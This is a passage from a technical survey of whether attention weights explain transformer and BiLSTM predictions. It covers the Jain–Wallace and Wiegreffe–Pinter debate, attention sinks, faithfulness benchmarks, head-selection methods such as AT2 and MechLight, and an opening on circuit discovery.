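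The masking result is harder to dismiss, because MACS achieved it without gradients, value vectors or repeated runs. But MACS does not use logits, so it cannot explain why the model preferred one word over another. At the end of the Impressionists prompt, it would give the same scores for "has" and "have", as rollout would.

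## Do attention weights show what the model relied on?

Attention-based explanations assume that a token with a large attention weight probably mattered to the output. In 2019, two groups of researchers tested this assumption by changing the attention weights in trained classifiers, and found that the predictions often stayed the same. A reply appeared within months, and researchers have since disagreed about whether those tests were fair and what "explanation" should mean.

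### Different weights, same prediction

Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, mostly studied BiLSTM classifiers. A BiLSTM is a recurrent network that reads a text word by word in both directions and produces one hidden vector per word. A single attention layer then takes a weighted sum of these vectors, and a final layer turns the sum into a prediction. Jain and Wallace reasoned that if the weights explain the prediction, they should agree with other measures of importance, and very different weights should lead to a different prediction.

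The table shows the average Kendall rank correlation between attention weights and two other measures. This correlation is the share of word pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders.

| Dataset | Gradients, BiLSTM | Leave-one-out, BiLSTM | Gradients, no mixing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews (IMDB), negative | 0.44 | 0.34 | 0.67 |
| Newsgroup posts, baseball | 0.07 | 0.06 | 0.79 |
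| Questions about CNN articles | 0.24 | 0.20 | 0.50 |
| Questions that need two facts (bAbI) | -0.02 | -0.01 | 0.68 |

The last column comes from a simpler network that processes each word separately before the attention layer. Its attention weights agree with the gradients much better, so the low correlations seem to come from the way a BiLSTM mixes information across words before the attention layer. Jain and Wallace acknowledge that gradients and leave-one-out are not a ground truth, but the two measures agreed with each other more closely than either agreed with attention, by 0.2 to 0.25 on average.

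For the second test, they kept the hidden vectors fixed and replaced the weights. Shuffling the weights at random often changed the output very little, even when one word had held most of the weight. They then searched for weights that differed as much as possible from the originals while changing the output by at most 0.01. In one film review, the original weights highlight "waste", from the phrase "what a waste of time", and the new ones highlight "was". With either set, the model predicts "negative" with the same high confidence. For many texts, the search found weights almost as different from the originals as possible. Medical records that the model classified as showing diabetes were an exception. Moving attention away from the originally highlighted words did change the prediction for these records, probably because they contain a few decisive words.

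Such results are possible because a weighted average depends on the vectors as well as the weights. If a BiLSTM has spread the meaning of "waste" across the whole review, the hidden vectors are all similar, and any set of weights gives about the same average.

### Erasing the highest weights

Serrano and Smith (2019), in *Is Attention Interpretable?*, tested the weaker claim that the weights correctly rank the vectors entering the attention layer by importance, regardless of how earlier layers had processed the words. They set the highest weight to zero, rescaled the others to sum to 1, and checked whether the predicted class changed. They then repeated the test with a randomly chosen weight.

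Serrano and Smith tested classifiers that attend to whole sentences on four datasets. In 84% to 90% of cases, neither erasing the highest attention weight nor erasing a random one changed the predicted class. In another 8% to 12%, only erasing the highest weight changed it. The highest weight therefore mattered more than a random one, but erasing it rarely changed the prediction, even though these classifiers typically attended to ten sentences or fewer. Serrano and Smith suggest that redundancy is part of the reason, since any of several sentences may be enough to show that a question is about sports. Leave-one-out gives "awful" and "dreadful" scores of zero for the same reason.

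To get around the redundancy, Serrano and Smith erased weights one after another, starting from the top of the attention ranking, until the model's predicted class changed. They compared this with a ranking by the gradient of the decision with respect to each weight. In all 16 models with an encoder that mixes words or sentences, the gradient ranking changed the class with fewer erasures at least 1.6 times as often as the attention ranking did. In models without such an encoder, attention did about as well as gradients or better. They conclude that attention is a noisy indicator of importance and can't justify a decision on its own.

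### Attention as one explanation among several

Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, accepted the correlation results but criticized the search for alternative weights. Jain and Wallace had changed the weights separately for each text, without changing the part of the network that computes them, so a trained model might never produce the weights they found. The search's success was also unsurprising, because an average IMDB review has 179 words, which gave the search 179 numbers to adjust to reach a single output.

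Wiegreffe and Pinter therefore trained complete adversarial models. Each one learned to match the original model's predictions $\hat{y}$ while moving its attention weights $\alpha$ away from the original's:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathrm{TVD}(\hat{y}_{\text{adv}}, \hat{y}_{\text{orig}}) - \lambda\, \mathrm{KL}(\alpha_{\text{adv}} \,\|\, \alpha_{\text{orig}})$$

TVD measures the distance between the predictions, KL measures the difference between the attention weights, and $\lambda$ sets how much that difference counts. On IMDB, an adversary with very different attention weights reached an F1 score (a measure of accuracy) of 0.906, compared with 0.902 for the original model. However, for the same change in the predictions, the weights couldn't move as far from the original ones as they did in Jain and Wallace's search.

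Wiegreffe and Pinter also replaced the learned attention weights with equal ones. F1 fell only from 0.964 to 0.960 on a dataset of news topics, but from 0.775 to 0.706 on the diabetes records. They argue that a dataset where the model doesn't need attention can't show whether attention explains anything, so they dropped both news datasets. A heatmap of the weights alone doesn't show this difference, because the model produces weights whether or not it needs them.

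Their most favorable result for attention comes from a simple network that processes each word separately. They gave it fixed attention weights from different sources and compared how well it learned the task with each set.

| Source of the weights | Diabetes | Anemia | Short film reviews (SST) | IMDB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
| Learned by the simple network | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
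| Original BiLSTM | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
| Adversarial BiLSTM | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

The original weights were more useful than the ones the simple network learned itself, and on three of the four datasets the adversarial weights were much worse. Attention weights therefore pick out words that are informative for the task, but this doesn't show that the BiLSTM relied on those words. An adversarial model could make nearly the same predictions with weights that were useless to the simple network, so good predictions don't require informative weights.

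Wiegreffe and Pinter say that attention provides "an explanation; not the explanation". The existence of alternatives is harmless if an explanation only has to be plausible, but they agree that the adversarial alternatives should make researchers hesitate if it has to be faithful. They therefore disagree with Jain and Wallace less than the two titles suggest.

### The case for attribution methods

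Bastings and Filippova (2020), in *The elephant in the interpretability room*, asked why anyone needed attention to explain predictions. The researchers in the dispute mostly wanted to know which input words mattered most to a prediction, and they had in mind a developer who needs a faithful answer. Attribution methods, which Bastings and Filippova call saliency methods, address that question directly. They usually cover the whole computation from the input embeddings to the output, whereas attention weights describe only one step in the middle. A simple gradient also takes little extra computation. Critics repeatedly judged attention by its agreement with gradients, but anyone who trusts gradients as the standard could use them instead of attention.

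Pruthi and colleagues developed a way to train a model to put little attention on chosen words while still relying on them. A developer could use this method to hide a classifier's dependence on words such as "he" and "she".

Bastings and Filippova note that individual attribution methods have known problems and that a list of token scores can hardly explain a deep network in full. They also consider studying what attention heads do worthwhile in its own right.

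The evidence up to 2020 came mostly from BiLSTM classifiers with a single attention layer near the output. Bastings and Filippova point out that such classifiers barely need attention, while replacing the learned weights with equal ones badly damages a translation model. Attention weights could be more informative in a transformer, because only attention heads carry information between words, whereas a BiLSTM's recurrent part does so too. An earlier token can't affect the prediction at the last position unless some head attends to its position. But the weights could also be less informative, because a transformer has many layers of attention, and a large weight in any one of them may have little effect on the output. The BiLSTM experiments can't show which difference matters more.

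### Attention sinks

In decoders, the first token often receives far more attention than its content warrants, and researchers call such a token an attention sink. According to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), it sometimes gets 20% to 50% of the total, even when it only marks the start of the text. The softmax makes a head's weights sum to 1, so the weight has to go somewhere even when no token is relevant, and the first token is always available. Peng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *What Makes Position Zero Special?*, traced the sink to a small subnetwork that spans two blocks of the model. They found that the sink arises from the structure of attention in decoders and does not require the token to have any meaning.

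The sink's value vector is usually short, as Kobayashi and colleagues had found for the separator token in BERT. *Geometric Analysis of Token Selection in Multi-Head Attention* (2026) reports that it is 3 to 10 times smaller than a typical value vector in the same head. *Attention Sink Forges Native MoE in Attention Layers* (2026) treats it as zero, which gives a head's output a simple form:

$$y_i \approx (1 - a_{i,0}) \sum_{j \ge 1} \tilde{a}_{i,j}\, v_j$$

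Here $a_{i,0}$ is the weight on the first token and $\tilde{a}_{i,j}$ are the other weights, rescaled to sum to 1. If a head gives weights of 0.8, 0.15 and 0.05 to three tokens, its output is one fifth of $0.75\,v_1 + 0.25\,v_2$. The first token has the largest weight, but this mainly means that the head outputs little at this position.

Cunningham and Cirone (2026), in *Contribution Weights*, argue that sinks do more than absorb spare attention. They measure each token's share of a layer's output $o_i$ in the direction of that output:

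$$c_{ij} = a_{ij}\, \frac{\lVert \tilde{v}_j \rVert}{\lVert o_i \rVert} \cos(o_i, \tilde{v}_j)$$

The vector $\tilde{v}_j$ is the value vector after multiplication by $W_O$. The shares sum to 1 over all heads and tokens, but individual shares can be negative. Suppose a layer has one head and its vectors are single numbers. A sink has a weight of 0.6 and a value of -0.5, and another token has a weight of 0.4 and a value of 2. The output is -0.3 + 0.8 = 0.5, so the sink's share is -60% and the other token's is 160%. Cunningham and Cirone found that in trained decoders, too, the sink's vector points against those of the other tokens and suppresses weak signals. *BOS Summary* (2026) cites an analysis of vision-language models in which the sink carries global information that affects the output.

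They then compared measures of importance on four decoders with 7 to 8 billion parameters by setting the value vectors of high-scoring or low-scoring tokens to zero. Raw attention weights did worst, weights multiplied by vector length did better, and contribution weights did best. They left sinks, such as the first token, out of the main test because deleting them damages a model more than their meaning would explain. An explanation therefore can't drop the first token as noise, even though its large weight doesn't mean its content mattered. Contribution weights are also limited because they compare a token with the layer's output, not with a particular answer.

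### Mixed tokens and MLP layers

Serrano and Smith also varied how widely information from different words was mixed before the attention layer. With recurrent encoders that covered the whole text, they often had to erase a large share of the attention weights before the model's decision changed. They had to erase far fewer when the encoder combined only neighbouring words, and fewer still when there was no encoder. This suggests that after mixing, the importance of a position can differ from the importance of the word there. Transformers mix information across positions in every layer, which would explain why Abnar and Zuidema found that attention weights matched the importance of input tokens well only in the first layer.

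Attention weights also don't show what the MLP layers do. Two models could have identical attention weights for every prompt and still give different answers, because their MLP layers process the information gathered by attention differently. *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention* (Dangal and Shakya, 2026) cites evidence that GPT models store factual associations mainly in MLP layers. For a factual question, attention weights might show which name the model attended to but not where the answer came from.

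### The missing sign

An attention weight is never negative, so it doesn't show whether a word supports the prediction or works against it. In a restaurant review that contains both "good service" and "horrible garbage", a classifier may predict "negative" while attending strongly to both phrases. Someone reading a heatmap of the weights would count "good service" as a reason for the negative prediction.

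Liu, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking Attention-Model Explainability through Faithfulness Violation Test*, measured how often this happens. They removed the token with the largest absolute score and checked whether the model's confidence moved in the direction that the score's sign implied. If removing a token with a positive score raised the confidence, they counted a violation. They also combined attention with parts of the gradient to see which part helps.

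| Score | Yelp reviews | AG News | Questions about images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention weight | 31% | 28% | 40% |
| Weight × sign of gradient | 16% | 18% | 27% |
| Weight × size of gradient | 15% | 7% | 25% |
| Weight × gradient | 2% | 3% | 6% |

A token with no influence would probably fail about half the time, because removing it would slightly raise or lower the model's confidence roughly at random. Raw attention does only somewhat better. Adding only the gradient's sign keeps the same highest-scoring token, so the drop in the failure rate from 31% to 16% on Yelp comes entirely from labelling that token's effect correctly. Adding only the gradient's size leaves every score positive, so its similar improvement comes from choosing a different token. Raw attention therefore has two separate faults, and the full gradient helps with both. The cut-off at zero in gradient-weighted attention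 loses part of this benefit.

Gradient attribution also failed the test. Integrated gradients had a violation rate of 4% on one model and 23% on another, and violations generally became more common as Liu and colleagues added layers. They also found that sufficiency and comprehensiveness scores hardly change in response to these errors, because both measures remove many tokens at once. Their text classifiers were all recurrent or convolutional networks, and the only transformers they tested answered questions about images.

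### Moving attention in models that generate text

Dangal and Shakya studied this question in decoder models in July 2026, using GPT-2, OPT-1.3B and two LLaMA-3.2 models. They started from the idea that function words and punctuation, such as "of", "the" and commas, help a model keep track of earlier text. If so, and if these tokens help because the model attends to them, more attention to them should improve the model's predictions. They added a bonus to each such token's query-key score before the softmax, at every layer and head.

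With the largest bonus, the average attention weight on these tokens rose by 16% in OPT-1.3B (from 0.0113 to 0.0131) and by 24% in the smaller LLaMA model (from 0.0112 to 0.0139). However, the bonus did not improve performance overall. GPT-2 and the smaller LLaMA model showed no significant improvement. OPT-1.3B improved by an average of 1.6 percentage points at distances of 10 to 30 tokens but got slightly worse at longer distances, so the net effect was about zero. The larger LLaMA model got worse by up to 5 points, but this result comes from only two runs.

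Inserting new commas at clause boundaries did help, compared with inserting random words. Dangal and Shakya argue that a new comma adds a position where the model can compute something, whereas extra attention to an existing comma only makes the model draw more on what is already there. However, they inserted the random words at random places, so the position of the commas may account for part of the benefit.

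This is a more direct test than correlating weights with gradients, but the null result is weaker than it sounds. The increase of 16% to 24% is relative to a small starting value, so the average weight per token rose by less than 0.3 percentage points. Dangal and Shakya confirmed the increase only for tokens five positions back, but they looked for an effect mostly at longer distances. They also boosted all heads equally, which could hide a benefit from a few of them.

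Dangal and Shakya's other evidence is less convincing. They asked the models to recall a name from one of four similar facts. When the fact was 80 tokens back, OPT-1.3B ranked the right name first in 84% of trials, compared with 58.5% for the smaller LLaMA model. They argue from this that the decline of attention with distance doesn't predict retrieval. But attention declined less in OPT-1.3B (by 82%, against 90% in the LLaMA model), so the model that kept more of its attention also ranked the right name first more often, as one would expect if attention mattered.

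### Attention and gradients against random tokens

A faithfulness score is hard to interpret without knowing what random tokens would achieve. Basu and Chakraborty (2026), in *ICE*, add this baseline. They keep the 20% of tokens that an explanation ranks highest and measure how much of the prediction survives:

$$\mathrm{NSR} = \frac{s(\text{kept tokens}) - s(\text{empty})}{s(\text{full text}) - s(\text{empty})}$$

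Here $s$ is the model's score for its prediction. In their example, a model rates a short film review as positive with a score of 0.78. Keeping only "gorgeous" and "seductive" gives 0.72 and an empty text gives 0.50, so the two words preserve 0.22 / 0.28 = 79% of the signal. They repeat the measurement with 50 random sets of words of the same size. If the explanation beats 46 of them, its win rate is 92%. A win rate of 50% is no better than chance.

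Basu and Chakraborty tested seven decoders with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters on four English datasets. The following results are averages over the seven models, from tests in which all the other tokens were deleted.

| Dataset | Attention, average win rate | Gradients, average win rate | Attention, models below 50% | Gradients, models below 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 (short reviews) | 57% | 47% | 1 of 7 | 5 of 7 |
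| IMDB (long reviews) | 69% | 65% | 1 of 7 | 2 of 7 |
| e-SNLI (inference) | 73% | 59% | 0 of 7 | 2 of 7 |
| AG News (topics) | 56% | 49% | 2 of 7 | 5 of 7 |

The explanation did worse than random tokens in 18 of 56 cases, 14 of which involved gradients. In several short reviews, Llama 3.1's gradients ranked "a" highest and adjectives such as "gorgeous" low, and random tokens beat the explanation every time. However, nine of the 18 win rates are between 45% and 50%, close enough to chance that those explanations may be only as good as random tokens, not worse.

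On these figures, attention did better than gradients on all four datasets, contrary to what the 2019 experiments on BiLSTMs suggest. Basu and Chakraborty recommend gradients for classifying topics, but with deletion, attention had the higher win rate on AG News for six of the seven models. They did not run integrated gradients on the larger models because it needed too much memory, so the comparison doesn't cover the strongest gradient methods.

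The results also depend heavily on the test. When Basu and Chakraborty replaced the other tokens with text from unrelated examples instead of deleting them, attention's win rate for Llama 3.2 on e-SNLI fell from 86% to 43%, while gradients stayed at about 83%. For Qwen 2.5, attention stayed at 77% to 78% on the same dataset. The wording of the prompt also changed the results for GPT-2 on short reviews, where attention led gradients by 11 points under one prompt and trailed by 12 under another. A developer can't assume that either method is faithful for a new model and task without testing it there.

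That test is still needed when an explanation looks convincing. On e-SNLI, where people had marked the words that justify each answer, Basu and Chakraborty compared explanations' overlap with those words to the win rate for three models. The absolute correlation was below 0.04 for both attention and gradients, so explanations that highlighted the words a person would choose were no more likely to be faithful.

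The attention scores average over every head and layer, including heads that mostly attend to an attention sink. The win rates therefore don't show how well attention would do using only the heads that matter for the task.

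## Does choosing the right attention heads make attention reliable?

Many of the weakest attention-based explanations average the weights of all heads in a layer or model, even though heads do different jobs. *Query-Focused Retrieval Heads Improve Long-Context Reasoning and Re-ranking* (2025) describes Wu and colleagues' discovery of "retrieval heads", which copy words from a long prompt into the answer. Tran, Dang and colleagues note in *MultAttnAttrib* (2026) that fewer than 5% of heads are retrieval heads.

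Averaging attention across heads can hide the head that copies the answer. Suppose a model has 100 heads and copies its answer from sentence A. One head does the copying and puts 0.9 of its attention on A and 0.02 on an irrelevant sentence B. The other 99 heads each put 0.02 on A and 0.04 on B. The averages are 0.029 for A and 0.040 for B, so B ranks higher. The copying head alone would give the right ranking, but someone has to identify it first.

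### One coefficient per head

In *Learning to Attribute with Attention*, Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry (2025) illustrate how heads differ with a report on an American football game. They asked Phi-3.5-mini for the length of the kicker's shortest field goal. It answered 21 yards, and added that he had made three, from 27, 21 and 25 yards. While it wrote that list, a head in layer 19 attended to the same three numbers in the report. Two other heads attended to words that seem unrelated.

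Their method, AT2 (Attribution with Attention), gives every head a coefficient $\theta_{\ell h}$ for how far to rely on it. The score of a source $s_i$, which can be a token, a sentence or a whole passage, is a weighted sum over all $L$ layers and $H$ heads per layer:

$$\tau_i = \sum_{\ell=1}^{L} \sum_{h=1}^{H} \theta_{\ell h}\, \bar{a}_{\ell h}(s_i)$$

Here $\bar{a}_{\ell h}(s_i)$ is the total attention that head $h$ in layer $\ell$ gives to the tokens of $s_i$, averaged over the tokens of the response. With equal coefficients, the formula gives the same ranking as averaged attention.

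Cohen-Wang and colleagues fit the coefficients to the results of ablations:

1. The model responds to 2,000 training prompts.
2. For each response, they switch off a random half of the prompt's tokens by stopping every head from attending to them. They record the new probability of the original response on a logit scale, and repeat this 32 times with different tokens.
3. For each of the 32 runs, they add up the scores $\tau_i$ of the tokens that were left on. The sum is AT2's prediction.
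4. They adjust the coefficients until the predictions correlate as strongly as possible with the recorded results.

ContextCite fits a new surrogate model for every response it explains, while AT2 reuses its coefficients for all later responses from the same language model and needs only the attention weights.

AT2 gives a head the same coefficient wherever it attends, so "good service" and "horrible garbage" would get scores with the same sign if the same heads attended to both. AT2 therefore only partly solves the problem of the missing sign.

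### Top-k drop and the linear datamodeling score

Cohen-Wang and colleagues evaluate the scores with two measures. The top-k drop is the fall in the log-probability of the response $Y$ when the $k$ highest-scoring sources are missing from the input $X$:

$$\text{top-}k\text{ drop} = \log p(Y \mid X) - \log p(Y \mid X \text{ without the top } k)$$

It is a form of comprehensiveness, and it depends only on which sources rank highest. The linear datamodeling score (LDS) takes all the scores into account. The evaluators draw $m$ random subsets of the sources, keep only the sources in each subset, and record the probability of the response, $f(v^{(j)})$. The vector $v^{(j)}$ has a 1 for each source they keep and a 0 for each one they remove. The LDS is the rank correlation $\rho$ between these probabilities and the summed scores of the sources that remain:

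$$\text{LDS} = \rho\left( \left\{ f(v^{(j)}) \right\}_{j=1}^{m},\ \left\{ \sum_i v^{(j)}_i \tau_i \right\}_{j=1}^{m} \right)$$

The film review with "awful" and "dreadful" shows how the top-k drop and the LDS differ. Its output was $\min(1, x_1 + x_2)$. Suppose a method gives each word a score of 0.5. If we measure the drop in the output itself, without the logarithm, the top-1 drop is 0 because the remaining word is enough, and the top-2 drop is 1. For the LDS, we can keep both words, only the first, only the second, or neither. The outputs are then 1, 1, 1 and 0, and the summed scores are 1, 0.5, 0.5 and 0, which gives a rank correlation of 0.82. No pair of scores could reach 1, because adding scores can't represent the fact that the second word adds nothing once the first is present. AT2 has this limitation too, and Cohen-Wang and colleagues acknowledge that attention weights don't capture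 interactions between tokens.

### Results and cost

On news summaries and three question-answering datasets, AT2 beat both averaged attention and gradient size on every measure. It performed about as well as ContextCite did with many ablations per response. This held even for Phi-3.5-mini, where averaged attention did poorly. Coefficients trained on a general set of instructions worked about as well as those trained on the task itself.

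Kang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Real-Time Visual Attribution Streaming in Thinking Model*, applied the same design to models that reason about images. The sources are regions of the image, and the learned coefficients again weight the attention heads. These are their averages over five kinds of task for Qwen3-VL-8B:

| Method | LDS | Top-5 drop | Seconds per 10 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random scores | 0.31 | 0.10 | 0.010 |
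| Averaged attention | 0.40 | 0.29 | 0.020 |
| Input gradients | 0.64 | 0.76 | 2.80 |
| AttnLRP | 0.71 | 0.89 | 2.60 |
| Learned head coefficients | 0.72 | 1.00 | 0.024 |

Random scores reached an LDS of 0.31, probably because keeping more regions raises both the sum of any positive scores and the probability of the response. Averaged attention did little better than that baseline. The learned coefficients matched AttnLRP in about a hundredth of the time.

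However, when Kang and colleagues trained the coefficients on one kind of task and tested them on another, the LDS fell from 0.70–0.74 to 0.53–0.65. Training on a mixture of tasks restored it. A developer therefore needs training prompts that resemble the responses to be explained, or at least a varied set of prompts.

Training AT2 takes about as much computation as 64,000 forward passes of the language model. After that, explaining a response takes less than half the time of one forward pass and less than an eighth of the time of a backward pass, even if the software has to recompute attention weights that a fast implementation didn't store. Fitting a separate surrogate model to each response takes at least 32 forward passes to reach similar quality. AT2 therefore starts to save computation after about 2,000 responses, or after about 250 if each surrogate model uses 256 forward passes. A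 chatbot with many users would soon pass either number, but a researcher who wants to explain a few dozen responses would use less computation by fitting a surrogate model to each.

### A compressed form of ablation

AT2's training objective is almost the same as the LDS, since both are correlations between summed scores and the results of random ablations. Part of AT2's lead over gradients and averaged attention therefore comes from being the only one of the three that was fitted to this measure. But AT2 was tested on new examples, so the result still shows that attention weights contain enough information to predict the effect of removing a source, which the dispute about attention had left open.

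The attention weights don't show which heads to trust, though. AT2 uses ablations to identify them, so it is best understood as a compressed form of perturbation attribution. Cohen-Wang and colleagues call the surrogate model fitted to a single response "an oracle of sorts" for AT2.

If ablations are misleading, the coefficients can be too. Trinh, Zhu and Szyller (2026), in *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows*, studied passages that support an answer the model already knows. Removing such a passage hardly changes the response, so it can get a score near zero. They fine-tuned three models on part of the relevant knowledge and compared the rankings from ContextCite and three other methods before and after. On a scale where 1 means identical rankings, agreement was only 0.34 to 0.56. Top-k drop and LDS can't reveal the problem because they also rely on removal. ContextCite's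 LDS was as high as 0.97 on one question-answering dataset.

The passage and the model's memory can each supply the answer, so a score near zero for the passage is accurate as contributive attribution. But a reader who wants to check the answer still needs the passage.

AT2 may also make the opposite error, assigning a high score to a passage that the model did not use. In *On Mechanistic Circuits for Extractive Question-Answering*, Basu, Morariu and colleagues (2025) found that a single head could locate the answer in a passage better than several established methods. But such heads still attended strongly to the answer in the passage when the model was answering from memory, so AT2 could make this error if it gives such a head a large coefficient.

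One test of AT2 measures the quality of the model's answers rather than the probability of its original response. On HotpotQA, a dataset of questions that each require two passages out of several, Cohen-Wang and colleagues kept only the passages that AT2 ranked highest and let the model answer again. Its answers improved, and they improved more than when a surrogate model fitted to 32 ablations ranked the passages. So AT2 can sometimes outperform the method that trained it when that method uses few ablations, perhaps because 32 ablations of one prompt give noisy scores, while AT2's coefficients draw on 64,000 ablations.

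The same paper points out that a model choosing between "cat" and "dog" attends to tokens relevant to both. AT2, like rollout and MACS, therefore can't explain why the model preferred one word over the other.

### Choosing a head by what it writes

MechLight selects heads without ablations. Sun, Atanasova and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation Framework for Highlight Explanations of Context Utilisation in Language Models*, designed it for cases with two competing answers, such as one from a passage ($c$) and one from the model's memory ($m$). At the position where the answer begins, each head adds a vector $r^{(\ell,h)}$ to the residual stream. Its direct contribution to the logit difference is

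$$S^{(\ell,h)} = (W_c - W_m) \cdot r^{(\ell,h)}$$

where $W_c$ and $W_m$ are the rows of the final matrix that produce the two answers' logits. MechLight picks the head that most favors the answer the model gave, and highlights the tokens that this head attends to.

MechLight can use different heads to explain different answers because it starts from a logit difference, but it needs both candidate answers in advance. Its formula also doesn't account for later layers, which can cancel what a head has written.

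Sun and colleagues then built a test in which the source of each answer is known. They kept only questions where the passage contradicts what the model answers without it. If the model then gives the passage's answer, it must have used the passage. For example, a football club called Newport County has its headquarters in Newport, and the test uses four setups with made-up alternatives:

| Setup | What the model reads before the question |
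|---|---|
| Conflicting | A passage that places the club in Ankara |
| Irrelevant | A passage that places a wrestling company in Santiago |
| Double-conflicting | A passage that places the club in Ankara and one that places it in Calgary |
| Mixed | The passage about Santiago, then the one about Ankara |

The questions came from the World Capital, CounterFact, Fakepedia and ConflictQA datasets. The five models, which had 1.5 to 7 billion parameters, were GPT2-XL, two sizes of Pythia and two of Qwen2.5. Sun and colleagues compared MechLight with integrated gradients, the attention of a single head, and feature ablation, which replaces one token at a time with padding.

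The first two rows of the table below show how much the five highest scores reduce uncertainty about where the answer came from, with 100% meaning that they reveal the source completely. The last two rows show how highly each method ranks the answer itself within the text, where 1 means that the answer always comes first and 0.5 corresponds to second place. These values are medians for one passage, except for attention, and averages for two passages.

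| | Feature ablation | Integrated gradients | Attention | MechLight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passage or memory? (conflicting) | 19.8% | about 9% | about 9% | 16.5% |
| Which of two passages? | 17.9% | lower | lower | 24.9% |
| Finding the answer, one passage | 0.175 | 0.310 | 0.147 | 0.345 |
| Finding the answer, two passages | varied widely | 0.436 | 0.162 | 0.526 |

MechLight did best overall, although feature ablation was better at distinguishing passage from memory in the conflicting setup. Even MechLight's best result leaves three quarters of the uncertainty about the source unresolved.

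Three details of the comparison favor MechLight. First, MechLight picks a head that promotes the answer the model gave, so it may use one head when the answer came from the passage and another when it came from memory, and that difference alone could reveal the source. Second, integrated gradients used only 10 steps, fewer than the 20 to 300 that Sundararajan and colleagues recommend. Third, the attention baseline uses the single most influential head in the last layer rather than an average over heads, so it already involves a choice of head. The results show that the choice of head matters and that the last layer is a poor place to choose one from, but they don't show how MechLight would compare with averaged attention or AT2.

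### Long passages and their order

All four methods did worse on longer passages, except in the irrelevant setup, where they located the answer slightly better. The passages in Fakepedia and ConflictQA are 13 to 19 times as long as those in the other two datasets. With a conflicting passage from ConflictQA, every method struggled to rank the answer among its ten highest tokens.

The order of two long passages also affected the results. Feature ablation and integrated gradients tended to favor the later passage, next to the question, even when the model had taken its answer from the earlier one. MechLight and the attention baseline tended to favor the earlier passage. Swapping the passages did not remove these preferences, so their content can't explain them. Sun and colleagues can't tell whether the preferences come from the models, which may depend more on some positions, or from the methods.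 Since the two pairs of methods erred in opposite directions on the same models, at least one pair must be misleading.

They also examined 50 failures from each dataset in which the model copied the answer from the passage but the answer was not among the five highest-scoring tokens. In about half of the failures on World Capital and ConflictQA, the highlights fell on words in the question, such as "What". Other highlights fell on names near the answer, or on punctuation and words such as "The". Some of the highlights on the question may not be real errors. The model needs the question to know which fact to copy, so a faithful explanation could give it a high score.

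### When removal gives a different ranking

Sun and colleagues also ran the standard removal tests on two of the models and two of the datasets, using both one and two conflicting passages. MechLight came third or last of the four methods on comprehensiveness in all eight comparisons. The gap was largest for Pythia-6.9B with two passages from Fakepedia, where MechLight scored 1,023 and integrated gradients scored 1,685. On sufficiency, MechLight was best in four of the eight.

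MechLight does best when tested on finding the source of a copied answer, and poorly when tested on removing whatever the model depends on. Both results can be correct, because a head that copies "Ankara" points to "Ankara" but may miss the club's name, the word "headquarters" and the question, all of which affect the model's confidence. The removal tests also produce unnatural text. A developer who wants to show users where an answer came from has reason to prefer MechLight, but it is a weaker choice for finding everything that influenced the answer.

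### Heads that copy and heads that don't

In the MechLight benchmark, the answer always appears word for word in the passage. This favors heads that copy text, as do many searches for useful heads. According to *Query-Focused Retrieval Heads Improve Long-Context Reasoning and Re-ranking*, searching for copying heads may miss heads that retrieve a paraphrase or combine facts, and the heads found this way generalize poorly to other domains.

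*HeadMem* (2026) found that retrieval heads in Llama and Mistral behaved like induction heads, which find an earlier occurrence of a token and attend to whatever followed it. The heads looked up words from the question in the text and missed evidence that shared no word with the question. Llama still relied on them, since switching off the top 64 lowered its score on a long-text retrieval test from 82.5 to 7.1, while switching off 64 random heads typically lowered it to about 48. An explanation based on these heads would therefore show an important part of the model's retrieval but leave out evidence worded differently from the question.

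*Logit-Contribution Scoring Identifies Non-Literal Retrieval Heads* (2026) points out that attention-based searches also miss heads that transform the content they attend to. For example, a head might attend to "Eiffel Tower" and write information that favors "Paris", because its OV circuit changes the content. The paper proposes scoring each head by what it adds to the answer's logit. MechLight's selection step is similar, so it could in principle find such a head, but a benchmark where the answer is always in the text can't test whether it does.

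For questions that require reasoning, *Retrieval Heads are Dynamic* (2026) replaces copying with a broader criterion, the share of a head's attention that falls on the supporting facts. Using it still requires knowing which facts those are.

The best heads also depend on the kind of input. Tran and colleagues used 90 labelled examples to select eight heads for locating the evidence for an answer in documents with text and images. One of the best heads for text was the worst for images. To select heads, they replaced the evidence with unrelated material and measured how much each head's attention to that place fell. On a scale from 0 to 1 for matching the correct evidence, heads selected this way scored 0.776 for images, compared with 0.712 for heads chosen by their attention alone. For text, both selections scored about 0.60, below the 0.712 of TracLLM, a perturbation method. The selection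 procedure tests whether a head responds to the content of the evidence, but not whether the model's answer depends on that head.

Selecting heads may also bring no benefit. *Revisiting Long-context Modeling from Context Denoising Perspective* (2025) used attention heads to find relevant facts in a task that requires simple inferences, such as working out what lies west of an office. The 30 heads that retrieved the most relevant information performed about as well as an average over all heads, so the paper kept the average. However, it chose those heads by their attention scores, and coefficients fitted to the effects of ablations, as in AT2, might have given a different result.

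## What does circuit discovery look for inside a transformer?

Circuit discovery treats attention heads and the connections between them as the explanation. Methods such as AT2 and MechLight choose heads carefully, but their output is a score for each piece of text.

### The model as a graph

We can draw a transformer's computation as a graph. The nodes are components, such as attention heads and MLP layers, and an edge connects each component to every later one that reads its output. Every component reads from the residual stream, so it has an edge from every component in earlier layers. GPT-2 small, a 2019 model used in many circuit studies, has 12 layers of 12 heads, so its heads alone form 9,504 connected pairs.

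*Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien et al., 2022) defines a circuit as a subgraph of the model's computational graph that is responsible for some behaviour. To test a proposed circuit, researchers replace the outputs of the components outside it with neutral values and check whether the circuit still produces the behaviour.

Researchers want a circuit to include a list of the parts that matter and an account of the algorithm those parts carry out. For the Impressionists prompt, the list might contain two heads whose removal makes the model predict "have". The account might add that one head finds the subject and the other copies the subject's grammatical number to the last position. Ferrando and colleagues likewise separate locating the relevant parts from understanding what information they process. The list can be right even if the account is wrong, because removing a head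 shows that it matters but not what it does.

### Where a head attends and what it copies

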